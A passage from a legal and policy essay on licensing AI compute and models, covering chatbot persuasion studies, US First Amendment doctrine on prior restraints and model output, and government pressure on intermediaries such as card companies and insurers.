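Europe already has a compute threshold that triggers an assessment of how well a model persuades people. The threshold only determines which developers must do the assessment, and the code gives cloud companies no role in enforcing it. The code also doesn't define which beliefs count as distorted. Each developer proposes its own measure, and the Commission's AI Office judges whether that measure is good enough.

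### How persuasive chatbots are

The case for including persuasion is that chatbots are good at it and may soon do a lot of it. Two large studies appeared on the same day in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted about nine minutes. The researchers compared them with a control group that the models did not try to persuade.

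When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the model moved people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Telling the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction, but also made the model less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

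In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 US presidential election. The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies measured for television and online ads. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

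Supporters of a persuasion duty can add that a company could quietly train a popular chatbot to favor its own interests, or a government's, and no single user would see enough conversations to notice. A required test would at least give outsiders results to compare. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its own safety framework tracks, so at least one leading developer thinks the risk is worth measuring.

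That April, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the framework it uses for severe risks and said it would deal with political misuse through its usage policies. There are good reasons to hesitate before treating persuasion as a severe risk. Participants in these studies were paid to talk about politics with a chatbot, which few voters would choose to do during a campaign. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for that in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaigning, but judged that ordinary campaigning was still much easier to scale.

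Training compute is also a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. In the British study, a tenfold increase in training compute made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be about 3 points behind one trained with 10²⁶, and further training aimed at persuasion can make up that difference. The researchers used such training to make a small downloadable model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A persuasion duty that begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations would miss a campaign that trained a small model in this way.

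The strongest objection is that elections are supposed to involve persuasion by argument. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering a lot of information, much of it true. A regulator could act only against the false part, but Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A limit on inaccuracy would therefore have penalized advocacy for those candidates more than advocacy for their opponents. The graders may well have been right about the facts, but conservatives would still have reason to ask who chose them, and the left would ask the same if a different government appointed the graders.

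### Telling a hazard test from a test of opinion

A hazard test checks for harm that occurs whatever anyone believes, such as deaths from nerve gas. A false story about an election does harm only if people believe it, so an official who wants to measure that harm first has to say what they should have believed. Fraud is somewhere in between, because it also works through belief, but a court can establish who the caller really was and how much money the victim lost.

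The difference matters because the 2024 definition uses the word "could." A rule about models that could design a new pathogen covers few models, and laboratory tests can help identify them. Since any model could write a falsehood, officials enforcing a rule about that would have to choose which models to pursue on some other basis.

Before adopting a proposed test, officials could have graders from opposing parties score the same model answers. If the graders agree on nearly every answer about weapons but split along party lines over disinformation, the disinformation test is measuring opinion. Officials could also reverse the politics of the prompts, as researchers do when they measure slant. A bomb recipe is equally dangerous whether the user claims to be an anarchist or a neo-Nazi, so the grade should be the same.

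A persuasion test can pass both checks if it measures only how far people move. But with a limit of 5 points, a chatbot that moves people 8 points toward vaccination with accurate facts would fail, while one that moves them 4 points away from it with invented facts would pass. To fix that, the regulator has to count false claims, which brings back the dispute over who decides what is false. It could count only falsehoods that a public record settles, such as a wrong polling date, a forged quotation or a chatbot's claim to be human. That would miss many misleading arguments, but graders from either party could apply it.

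Whether a safety duty becomes a rule on content depends as much on the remedy as on the test. If a model turns out to be very persuasive, its developer can limit automated accounts, look for coordinated campaigns and tell users when a client has instructed the chatbot to argue for something. These measures don't change which positions the model will defend, but retraining it to argue less well on chosen subjects does. The European code leaves much of the choice of remedy to the developer, subject to the AI Office's view of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

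## What courts would make of a compute or model license

An American developer that thought a license test was measuring its model's opinions could challenge the license under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A court would ask whether the license regulates expression, and then whether it depends on the content of that expression. The answers determine how strong a justification the government needs. If the license makes people get permission before they speak, the court would also check whether it has certain procedural safeguards.

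A rule that depends on content faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government has to show a compelling interest, such as preventing mass deaths, and show that the rule restricts no more speech than that interest requires. A rule that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content usually faces intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest then only has to be important and unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule can restrict somewhat more speech than the interest requires. If a rule doesn't regulate expression, courts will accept almost any reasonable purpose for it.

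The Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by the law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, compares safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which would be constitutional even though it would stop protesters from burning effigies. A court would probably treat a limit on compute the same way, unless it decides that chips have a special connection to speech or that the government's real aim is to control what models say.

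### Permission in advance

Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the fact, because a prior restraint keeps speech from reaching an audience at all. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

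Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to apply this demanding standard if the government makes AI research secret. They think a license to release a model is easier to defend because it would be an "administrative prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get permission under fair procedures. Both work for groups concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and want courts to uphold such licenses, but they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will strongly protect AI models.

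The procedures come largely from a case about film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, and the state admitted that it would have licensed the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the licensing scheme anyway. It held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court quickly and prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film. The censor may hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. In a 1971 case about imported pictures, the Court allowed customs officials 14 days to file suit and the trial court another 60 days to decide.

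A safety agency might struggle to keep to that timetable, because a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work can take months. Mark and Scher also want developers to make the case that a model will be safe before they start building it, but one of the safeguards they list puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. An agency could perhaps meet both requirements by making the developer supply test results and, if it refuses the license, proving in court that those results show a danger.

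*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned a license with hardly any standards. A suburb of Cleveland required newspapers to get an annual permit for racks on its sidewalks, and the mayor could add any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Court struck this down 4–3. It reasoned that a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of him, and that a court would have trouble detecting this afterwards. The newspaper could therefore sue without first applying for a permit. Critics of compute controls make the same argument when they predict that developers will comply before anyone orders them to. In *Lakewood*, the Court accepted it without proof that the mayor had abused his power.

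But the Court limited this reasoning to licenses closely connected to expression. For example, a city could misuse a building permit to punish a newspaper that wanted a new plant. But most people who need building permits aren't publishers, so the newspaper would have to allege actual abuse before a court stepped in. A license for data center chips in general resembles a building permit, while a license for training language models is closer to the permit for newspaper racks.

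If a license doesn't depend on content, the government has fewer procedural duties. Chicago required permits for park events with more than 50 people, and the Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that the deadlines from *Freedman* didn't apply. The city still needed clear standards and had to allow court review.

US chip export licensing has weak safeguards even by that measure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security's case-by-case decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, though courts can still hear constitutional claims. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged an earlier form of export licensing after the government told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 against the licensing rules on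 similar grounds. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no review by a court.

*Bernstein* isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could do so. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is speech. But as *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) points out, the *Junger* court applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the export rules were aimed at what encryption software does. Both cases were about publishing code, and neither court questioned the government's power to license hardware.

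Most of those affected by chip export rules may have no right to bring a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a data center company in Malaysia couldn't use the amendment to challenge a speech condition in its license. An American who wanted to use the models it runs might have a better claim. First Amendment protection is therefore weakest against existing US compute controls, and a domestic license would be much easier to challenge.

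### Ink, paper and chips

Governments can also burden publishers by taxing their materials. After English press licensing lapsed in 1695, Parliament turned to taxes instead, charging a duty on every newspaper sheet from 1712. Opponents came to call this duty and a separate duty on paper "taxes on knowledge". The Supreme Court relied on that history in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), when it struck down a Louisiana tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax fell on 13 newspapers, 12 of which had opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state's politics.

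*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) went further, because nobody had shown that Minnesota wanted to punish anyone. The state taxed the ink and paper that publishers used and exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974, only 14 of its 388 paid newspapers owed anything, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total:

$608,634 ÷ $893,355 ≈ 68%.

The Court struck down the tax even though that company would have paid more under an ordinary sales tax on its newspapers. It reasoned that a state that taxes the press separately can threaten to raise the tax, and can easily abuse this power if it taxes only a few publishers.

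Compute is like ink and paper in some ways. A developer can't make a large model without it, and a high threshold leaves only a few companies to regulate. Minnesota's tax exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have exempted about the first $100 million of rented compute at 2024 prices. A refused license is also a heavier burden than a tax, since the company can't pay and carry on.

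But data centers also run payrolls and weather forecasts, so a rule for all of them would be more like a tax on electricity, which newspapers pay along with everyone else. The comparison with ink gets stronger as a rule narrows from chips to AI training and then to language models. The number of companies covered matters too. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court upheld an Arkansas sales tax that covered cable television but not newspapers, partly because it fell on about 100 cable companies with varied programming. A license that applied to only five developers would look more like Minnesota's tax.

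The government would have a better reason for singling out AI than Minnesota had for singling out the press, though. Minnesota could have raised the same money by taxing businesses generally, but regulating businesses generally would not address the risk of AI-designed pathogens. The ink and paper cases would probably lead a court to examine a compute threshold more closely, but they would not require it to strike down a threshold based on the danger.

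### Whether a model's answers are speech

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects what an AI model writes. Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a model answers a question, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating. The model has no such rights. Its developer has never considered most of the ideas it produces and would reject some of them, and the user asked because they wanted something new. Salib compares developers to parents, who are not speaking when their children speak. He would still give the answers some protection, because people learn from them and use them to compose their own speech. But courts review burdens on listening, or on tools for speaking, more leniently than burdens on speech itself.

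Atkinson and colleagues go further, arguing that speech requires an intention to communicate, that models have none, and that users therefore have at most a weak right to receive the output. They cite a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court declined, in a footnote, to consider whether a city had violated a talking cat's right to free speech.

Barthold replies that readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the recipients' rights. On this view, a model's lack of rights matters no more than the Chinese government's did in that case. Salib accepts that listeners have an interest in receiving speech, so he and Barthold disagree mainly about how strongly the law protects it.

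Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the model itself is speech because it condenses a collection of texts that people chose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, will give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. He argues that parameters can be speech even though people can't read them, just as people can't read the pits on a compact disc. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or release of language models, which would cover most compute thresholds. He would be more lenient toward laws on the algorithms that run a model, because those algorithms are mainly instructions. Mark and Scher reach nearly the opposite result, expecting the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not parameters,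 which nobody writes.

Salib's argument is persuasive when a model describes the mating habits of a beetle its developer has never heard of, but weaker when the model discusses politics. Developers test their models for slant and train them to treat both sides of a dispute fairly, which is much like making an editor's choice. A court that looked for human decisions behind a model's answers would probably find them in the subjects a neutrality rule covers.

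### What judges have decided so far

The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a company expresses itself when it chooses and ranks other people's posts. It added that a state may not interfere with those choices to correct what it considers a biased mix of views. Barthold and Paradis both rely on this decision in their arguments about editorial control. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful.

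*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the closest precedent for cutting off a speech service's computing power. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the United States, and it enforced the order through intermediaries. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user, and the app had 170 million of them:

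170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted that Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from China. Some lawmakers had also worried that China would manipulate what users saw. The Court didn't rule on whether that concern could justify the law, because it found that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. It also stressed that its decision was narrow.

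By the same reasoning, the mention of "weaponized disinformation" in the November chip rule probably wouldn't lead a court to strike it down, since the government would have wanted the rule anyway for its effect on weapons and hacking. But this also means a good security reason can save a measure that some of its supporters want for its effect on speech.

The first judge to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025)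 warned that if the output wasn't speech, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The judge declined to send the question to an appeals court, and the case later settled. OpenAI now faces a similar dispute over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment can't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

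A ruling from March 2026 is more useful for judging a reporting rule. California makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and xAI argued that the state was indirectly trying to influence its models' viewpoints. Judge Jesus Bernal found nothing in the law's wording to support that, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, and refused to block the law, though he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

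Other 2026 rulings are mixed. In August, a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a social media company when it blocks content but not when it recommends it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). If judges applied that distinction to chatbots, they might protect a model's refusals more than its answers. In September, a judge enjoined Montana's political deepfake law over concerns about viewpoint discrimination. Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, objects that the law made criticism part of the offense.

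Delay in suing can also lose a developer its chance of an early injunction. In September, xAI failed to get a quick order against a Minnesota law on software that makes fake nude images because it had waited almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's critical account, *Judge* (2026). The same could happen to a developer that first tries to settle a licensing dispute quietly.

xAI has also sued over a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, claiming that it compels speech and favors one viewpoint. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but on the ground that the law denies people equal protection. A federal court has paused enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). None of these cases involved a license to use compute or release a model.

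### Three rules in court

Suppose Congress passed one of three laws for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The first requires the cloud company to report the customer's name, the amount of compute and the dates of the training run. The second forbids the company to run the model until an agency certifies that the model has passed published tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The third uses the same kind of license, but the test consists of 500 pairs of political prompts, and the model fails if more than 5% of the pairs show slant.

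| | Reporting threshold | License with hazard tests | License with neutrality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it regulate expression? | Only by compelling a report | Disputed | Yes, on most views |
| Does it depend on content? | Hardly | Disputed | Yes |
| Likely standard | Lenient or intermediate | Intermediate or strict | Strict |
| Procedures needed | None special to speech | Clear standards and court review, perhaps also the *Freedman* safeguards | All the *Freedman* safeguards |
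| Likely result | Upheld | Upheld if narrow, otherwise uncertain | Struck down |

#### The reporting threshold

Lu expects courts to accept a reporting requirement like the one in the first law, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that judges have become less predictable about factual disclosures. The Ninth Circuit used to uphold factual warnings fairly readily, including one about radiation from cell phones. But in 2024 it blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the law forced them to take positions on disputed political subjects.

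Requiring companies to report a count of operations is unlike the law that the Ninth Circuit blocked. A duty to report tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", like the one in President Biden's 2023 order, would be closer to that law. Lu adds that requiring cloud companies to write software to decrypt their customers' data for the report would probably be compelled speech.

Judge Bernal's reasoning may not fully fit the first law. He reasoned that public summaries help customers choose between models, but a confidential report to an agency doesn't do that. Still, governments routinely collect confidential reports from businesses, and not all free speech groups oppose disclosure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports California against xAI and asks courts to give transparency laws substantial leeway.

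#### The license with hazard tests

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would apply intermediate scrutiny to the second law because it targets what a model can do rather than the ideas it expresses. Their article defended SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to certify that a large model lacked extremely hazardous capabilities or take precautions against misuse. The governor later vetoed the bill. The three scholars would object if an agency rejected every certification unread or deliberately set standards that no model could meet.

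Someone who thinks a model's answers are speech would argue that the license depends on content, because the agency has to read the answers to grade the test. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny. Few judges would doubt that the government has a compelling interest in preventing an attack with a biological weapon. The dispute would be over how much lawful speech the license restricts, since denying a license blocks the whole model, including its tax advice and poems, because of a tiny share of its answers.

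A developer could argue that the government should instead require a filter for dangerous biology questions, or punish the company if the filter fails. That is a good argument for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the company can correct or withdraw it, but a poor one for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

Mark and Scher think the license could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that an attack would follow. But the Court emphasized that Americans could still say what they liked about those groups on their own, whereas refusing a license would keep a model from everyone.

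A 2025 decision, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, may help the government more. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, even though the law covers those sites because of their content. It reasoned that the law mainly kept minors from material they had no right to see and burdened adults only incidentally. The government could similarly argue that nobody has a right to working instructions for a biological weapon, and that the delay licensing causes to a model's other answers is incidental. The comparison isn't exact, because an adult can still visit the website after an age check, but the public can't use a model that has been refused a license.

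Safety training can also change a model's political answers by accident. Mark and Scher cite research finding that it can worsen some political biases, and they admit that a developer might call this censorship. A court would probably treat the change as a side effect as long as the agency didn't score political answers or tell the developer how to fix a failed test.

#### The license with a neutrality test

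The third law's test covers only political subjects, and a company that wanted to offer a socialist or conservative chatbot would have to make it argue the other side just as well. The government would defend the law by saying that balance favors neither side, but in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. In *Moody*, the Court also rejected the purpose of correcting a biased mix of views, so the license would probably fail even under intermediate scrutiny, which requires an interest unrelated to suppressing expression.

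The government's best precedent is the fairness doctrine for broadcasters, which was justified by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, but the Supreme Court declined to extend that reasoning to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The law on unconstitutional conditions gives the government more freedom to set requirements for what a chatbot says when it is buying the chatbot than when it is licensing one.

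Defenders of safety laws don't want the power the third law would give. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein write in Lawfare that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government "would be rightfully struck down". Mark and Scher cite the refusal of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests as an example of true censorship. On the other side, Paradis accepts that a law could stop AI systems from giving instructions for murder-for-hire or for making illegal drugs. EFF, the digital rights group, argues that chatbot output often deserves First Amendment protection but that the government may regulate it with rules tailored to a particular harm.

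The camps therefore disagree mainly about the second law, especially how broad it may be. Salib fears that the safety laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe would struggle under strict scrutiny, and that lawmakers would have to weaken them for courts to uphold them. A test that failed a model only for giving a complete recipe for a pathogen would be easy to defend. A test that also failed it for explaining early steps taught in university courses would prevent more attacks but block much more ordinary science.

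A neutrality license could violate the First Amendment even if Atkinson and colleagues are right that a model's answers aren't speech and users have hardly any right to receive them. FIRE fears that their view would let such a license escape the First Amendment altogether, but *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) suggests it wouldn't. The Supreme Court explained there that a government may punish libel, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, but may not punish only libel that criticizes the government. A court could apply the same principle to AI output and strike down a political test without first deciding whether the output is speech. An openly political license may therefore fail even without strong protection for AI models, though that protection would make a difference when an official hides a political purpose behind a safety test.

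### Licensing under the European Convention

European courts would start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the European Union. It protects freedom of expression but lets governments license broadcasters and cinemas. It permits other restrictions if a law provides for them and they are "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as public safety. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about a satellite dish, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as its content. A developer could use that decision to argue that refusing it compute restricts its expression. The court examines prior restraints very carefully but doesn't forbid them, so a narrow license with hazard tests would have a good chance of being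 upheld. A neutrality license would do better than in the United States. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the court upheld, by 14 votes to 3, a regulator's decision to revoke the license of a television channel that had favored the main opposition party. Milder penalties had failed to make the channel's news politically balanced.

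## How officials have pressed intermediaries to act against speech

An official who wants a chatbot to give different answers can telephone the company that rents computing power to its developer. Unlike a license with political conditions, which a court can strike down, a phone call can leave no written record for a judge to review. This kind of pressure on intermediaries, called jawboning, may be a threat or only an attempt to persuade. American law forbids threats and allows persuasion, so most of the court cases are about telling them apart.

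### Why the supplier is an easier target

In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School puts governments at one corner of a triangle, speakers at another, and the private companies that run the internet's infrastructure at the third. Governments used to control speech mainly by punishing speakers and publishers, which he calls old-school regulation. His earlier paper, *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), describes new-school regulation, in which governments control speech through search engines, payment systems and other services that speakers need.

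Balkin uses the term collateral censorship for cases where the state threatens company A in order to control what B says. This is less of a worry if A is a newspaper and B is its reporter, because a newspaper has its own reasons to defend what it prints. But a web host with thousands of customers loses little by dropping a few of them, while repeated trouble with the government could damage its whole business, so it tends to remove more speech than the law requires.

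Suppose a cloud company expects to make $1 million in profit from a small developer over the life of a contract, and an official could cost the company $100 million by holding up a permit. The company is better off financially dropping the developer if it sees more than a 1% chance that the official will hold up the permit. If the contract were worth $2 billion in profit, the company should keep the developer even if the official were certain to hold up the permit.

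Officials also have practical reasons to press suppliers rather than speakers. Speakers may be anonymous or abroad, but infrastructure companies are easy to find, and many want to do business with the government or stay on good terms with it. Balkin adds that governments ask more of these companies as they get better at monitoring their customers, because the companies can no longer say that they are unable to comply. Cloud companies can still say this about most of the models they host, but the monitoring that some supporters of compute controls want would make that claim less convincing.

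### A book distributor and two card companies

The leading American precedent is about paperbacks. In 1956, Rhode Island's legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could not ban books or fine anyone. The commission wrote to distributors on official stationery, listing titles it considered unfit for readers under 18. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions to the attorney general. Max Silverstein, who distributed Bantam's books in most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done, and Silverstein sent the books back.

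Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1 in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Silverstein had been legally free to ignore the commission, but the Court thought few people would ignore a thinly veiled threat of prosecution. It also didn't matter that the commission had written to the distributor and never to the publishers.

In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to pay for ads on Backpage, a classified advertising site. He had no regulatory power over either company, but he mentioned the federal law on money laundering in the letters. Dart believed that Backpage's adult section was promoting sex trafficking, and he had already lost a lawsuit against a similar site, Craigslist. One of his staff told Visa that the tone of the sheriff's coming press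 conference would change considerably if Visa cut its ties with Backpage. Someone at Visa described this as "blackmail" in an internal email. Both companies stopped serving Backpage within days.

In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the sheriff to stop and to send the card companies a copy of the order. Visa had said it didn't feel threatened, but Judge Richard Posner gave this little weight, asking what else one would expect a Visa executive to say.

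Dart may well have been right about Backpage. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. But Dart had acted by letter, without having to bring charges or produce evidence as the prosecutors did.

### The insurance regulator and the NRA

Maria Vullo had far more power over her targets. Under the Democratic governor Andrew Cuomo, she ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses and investigates insurers. In 2017, her department began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorsed, and found that the policy probably broke state law by covering some intentional shootings.

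After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurer Lloyd's. According to the NRA's complaint, which the courts took as true when deciding whether the case could proceed, she offered to overlook violations in other insurance policies if Lloyd's helped her campaign against gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review any relationship with the NRA and manage their "reputational risks".

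The insurers cut their ties with the NRA. The NRA's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) describes a "distraught telephone call" from the chairman of Lockton, which administered the policies. He said Lockton wanted to keep the NRA as a client but feared losing its license. Another company, which insured the NRA itself, refused to renew at any price. Lockton, Chubb and Lloyd's also admitted violations and paid penalties.

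The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (May 2024) that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law against its partners, but she may not use that enforcement to punish the NRA's advocacy. Lower courts had considered an official's tone and choice of words, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. The Court found these factors useful but treated none as decisive.

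On remand, the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) ended the case anyway by granting Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier decisions had made it clear that their conduct was illegal. The appeals court reasoned that the earlier decisions were about officials who pressed a speaker or a "conduit", such as a bookseller or a billboard company, while Vullo had pressed business partners about something that was not itself expression. The NRA replied that *Bantam Books* had settled the principle decades earlier. On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, so the NRA will get no damages from Vullo, although its case established an important rule.

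Compute providers fall on both sides of the appeals court's distinction. A cloud company that runs a public chatbot delivers the chatbot's answers to users, much as Silverstein delivered books. A cloud company that rents out chips for training is closer to Lloyd's, as is a company that sells chips. The 2024 ruling covers both kinds of provider, so an official who threatened either today would find it much harder to claim that the law was unclear.

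### Social media and the missing link

Four weeks after that ruling, the Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had accused the Biden administration of making platforms remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. White House staff had complained to the platforms repeatedly in 2021. That July, President Biden said the platforms were "killing people" with vaccine misinformation, and his communications director said the White House was reviewing the law that shields them from lawsuits over users' posts.

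To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show that they have an injury, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a court order would probably help. These plaintiffs wanted an injunction, so they also had to show that the injury was likely to happen again.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a 6–3 majority, found that the plaintiffs had failed. The platforms had their own policies on false medical claims and had begun enforcing some of them before the officials complained. An FBI agent had testified that platforms acted on only about half of the posts the bureau flagged, which suggests that they were still making their own decisions. The plaintiff with the strongest case, the health activist Jill Hines, could barely connect some of Facebook's past restrictions to the White House. The pressure had subsided by the time she sued, so she could not show that it was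 likely to lead Facebook to restrict more of her posts.

In August 2024, two months after the ruling, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the administration had "repeatedly pressured" his company over COVID-19 posts and that he regretted not objecting more openly. He also wrote that the company had made its own decisions to remove posts.

The Trump administration inherited the case and settled it in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from threatening social media companies to get the plaintiffs' lawful posts removed. The decree lasts ten years, protects only the plaintiffs, and covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. If an agency breaks it, the court can do little more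 than order the agency to withdraw what it said. The decree does not bind the White House, which had done much of the complaining, and does not mention cloud services or chatbots.

The Justice Department (2026) presented the settlement as a step toward undoing the Biden administration's abuses. In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, DiResta (2026) objects that the settlement contains no finding or admission that those abuses happened, and that by 2026 the government wanted to lose. Both administrations had political reasons for their positions, so the settlement is poor evidence of what the officials did in 2021.

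### A talk show host and two cloud customers

On September 17, 2025, Brendan Carr, the Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), discussed the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel on a podcast. In a monologue two days earlier, Kimmel had accused Trump's supporters of trying to dissociate themselves from the man charged with murdering the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," and added that companies could take action on Kimmel or the FCC would have more work to do.

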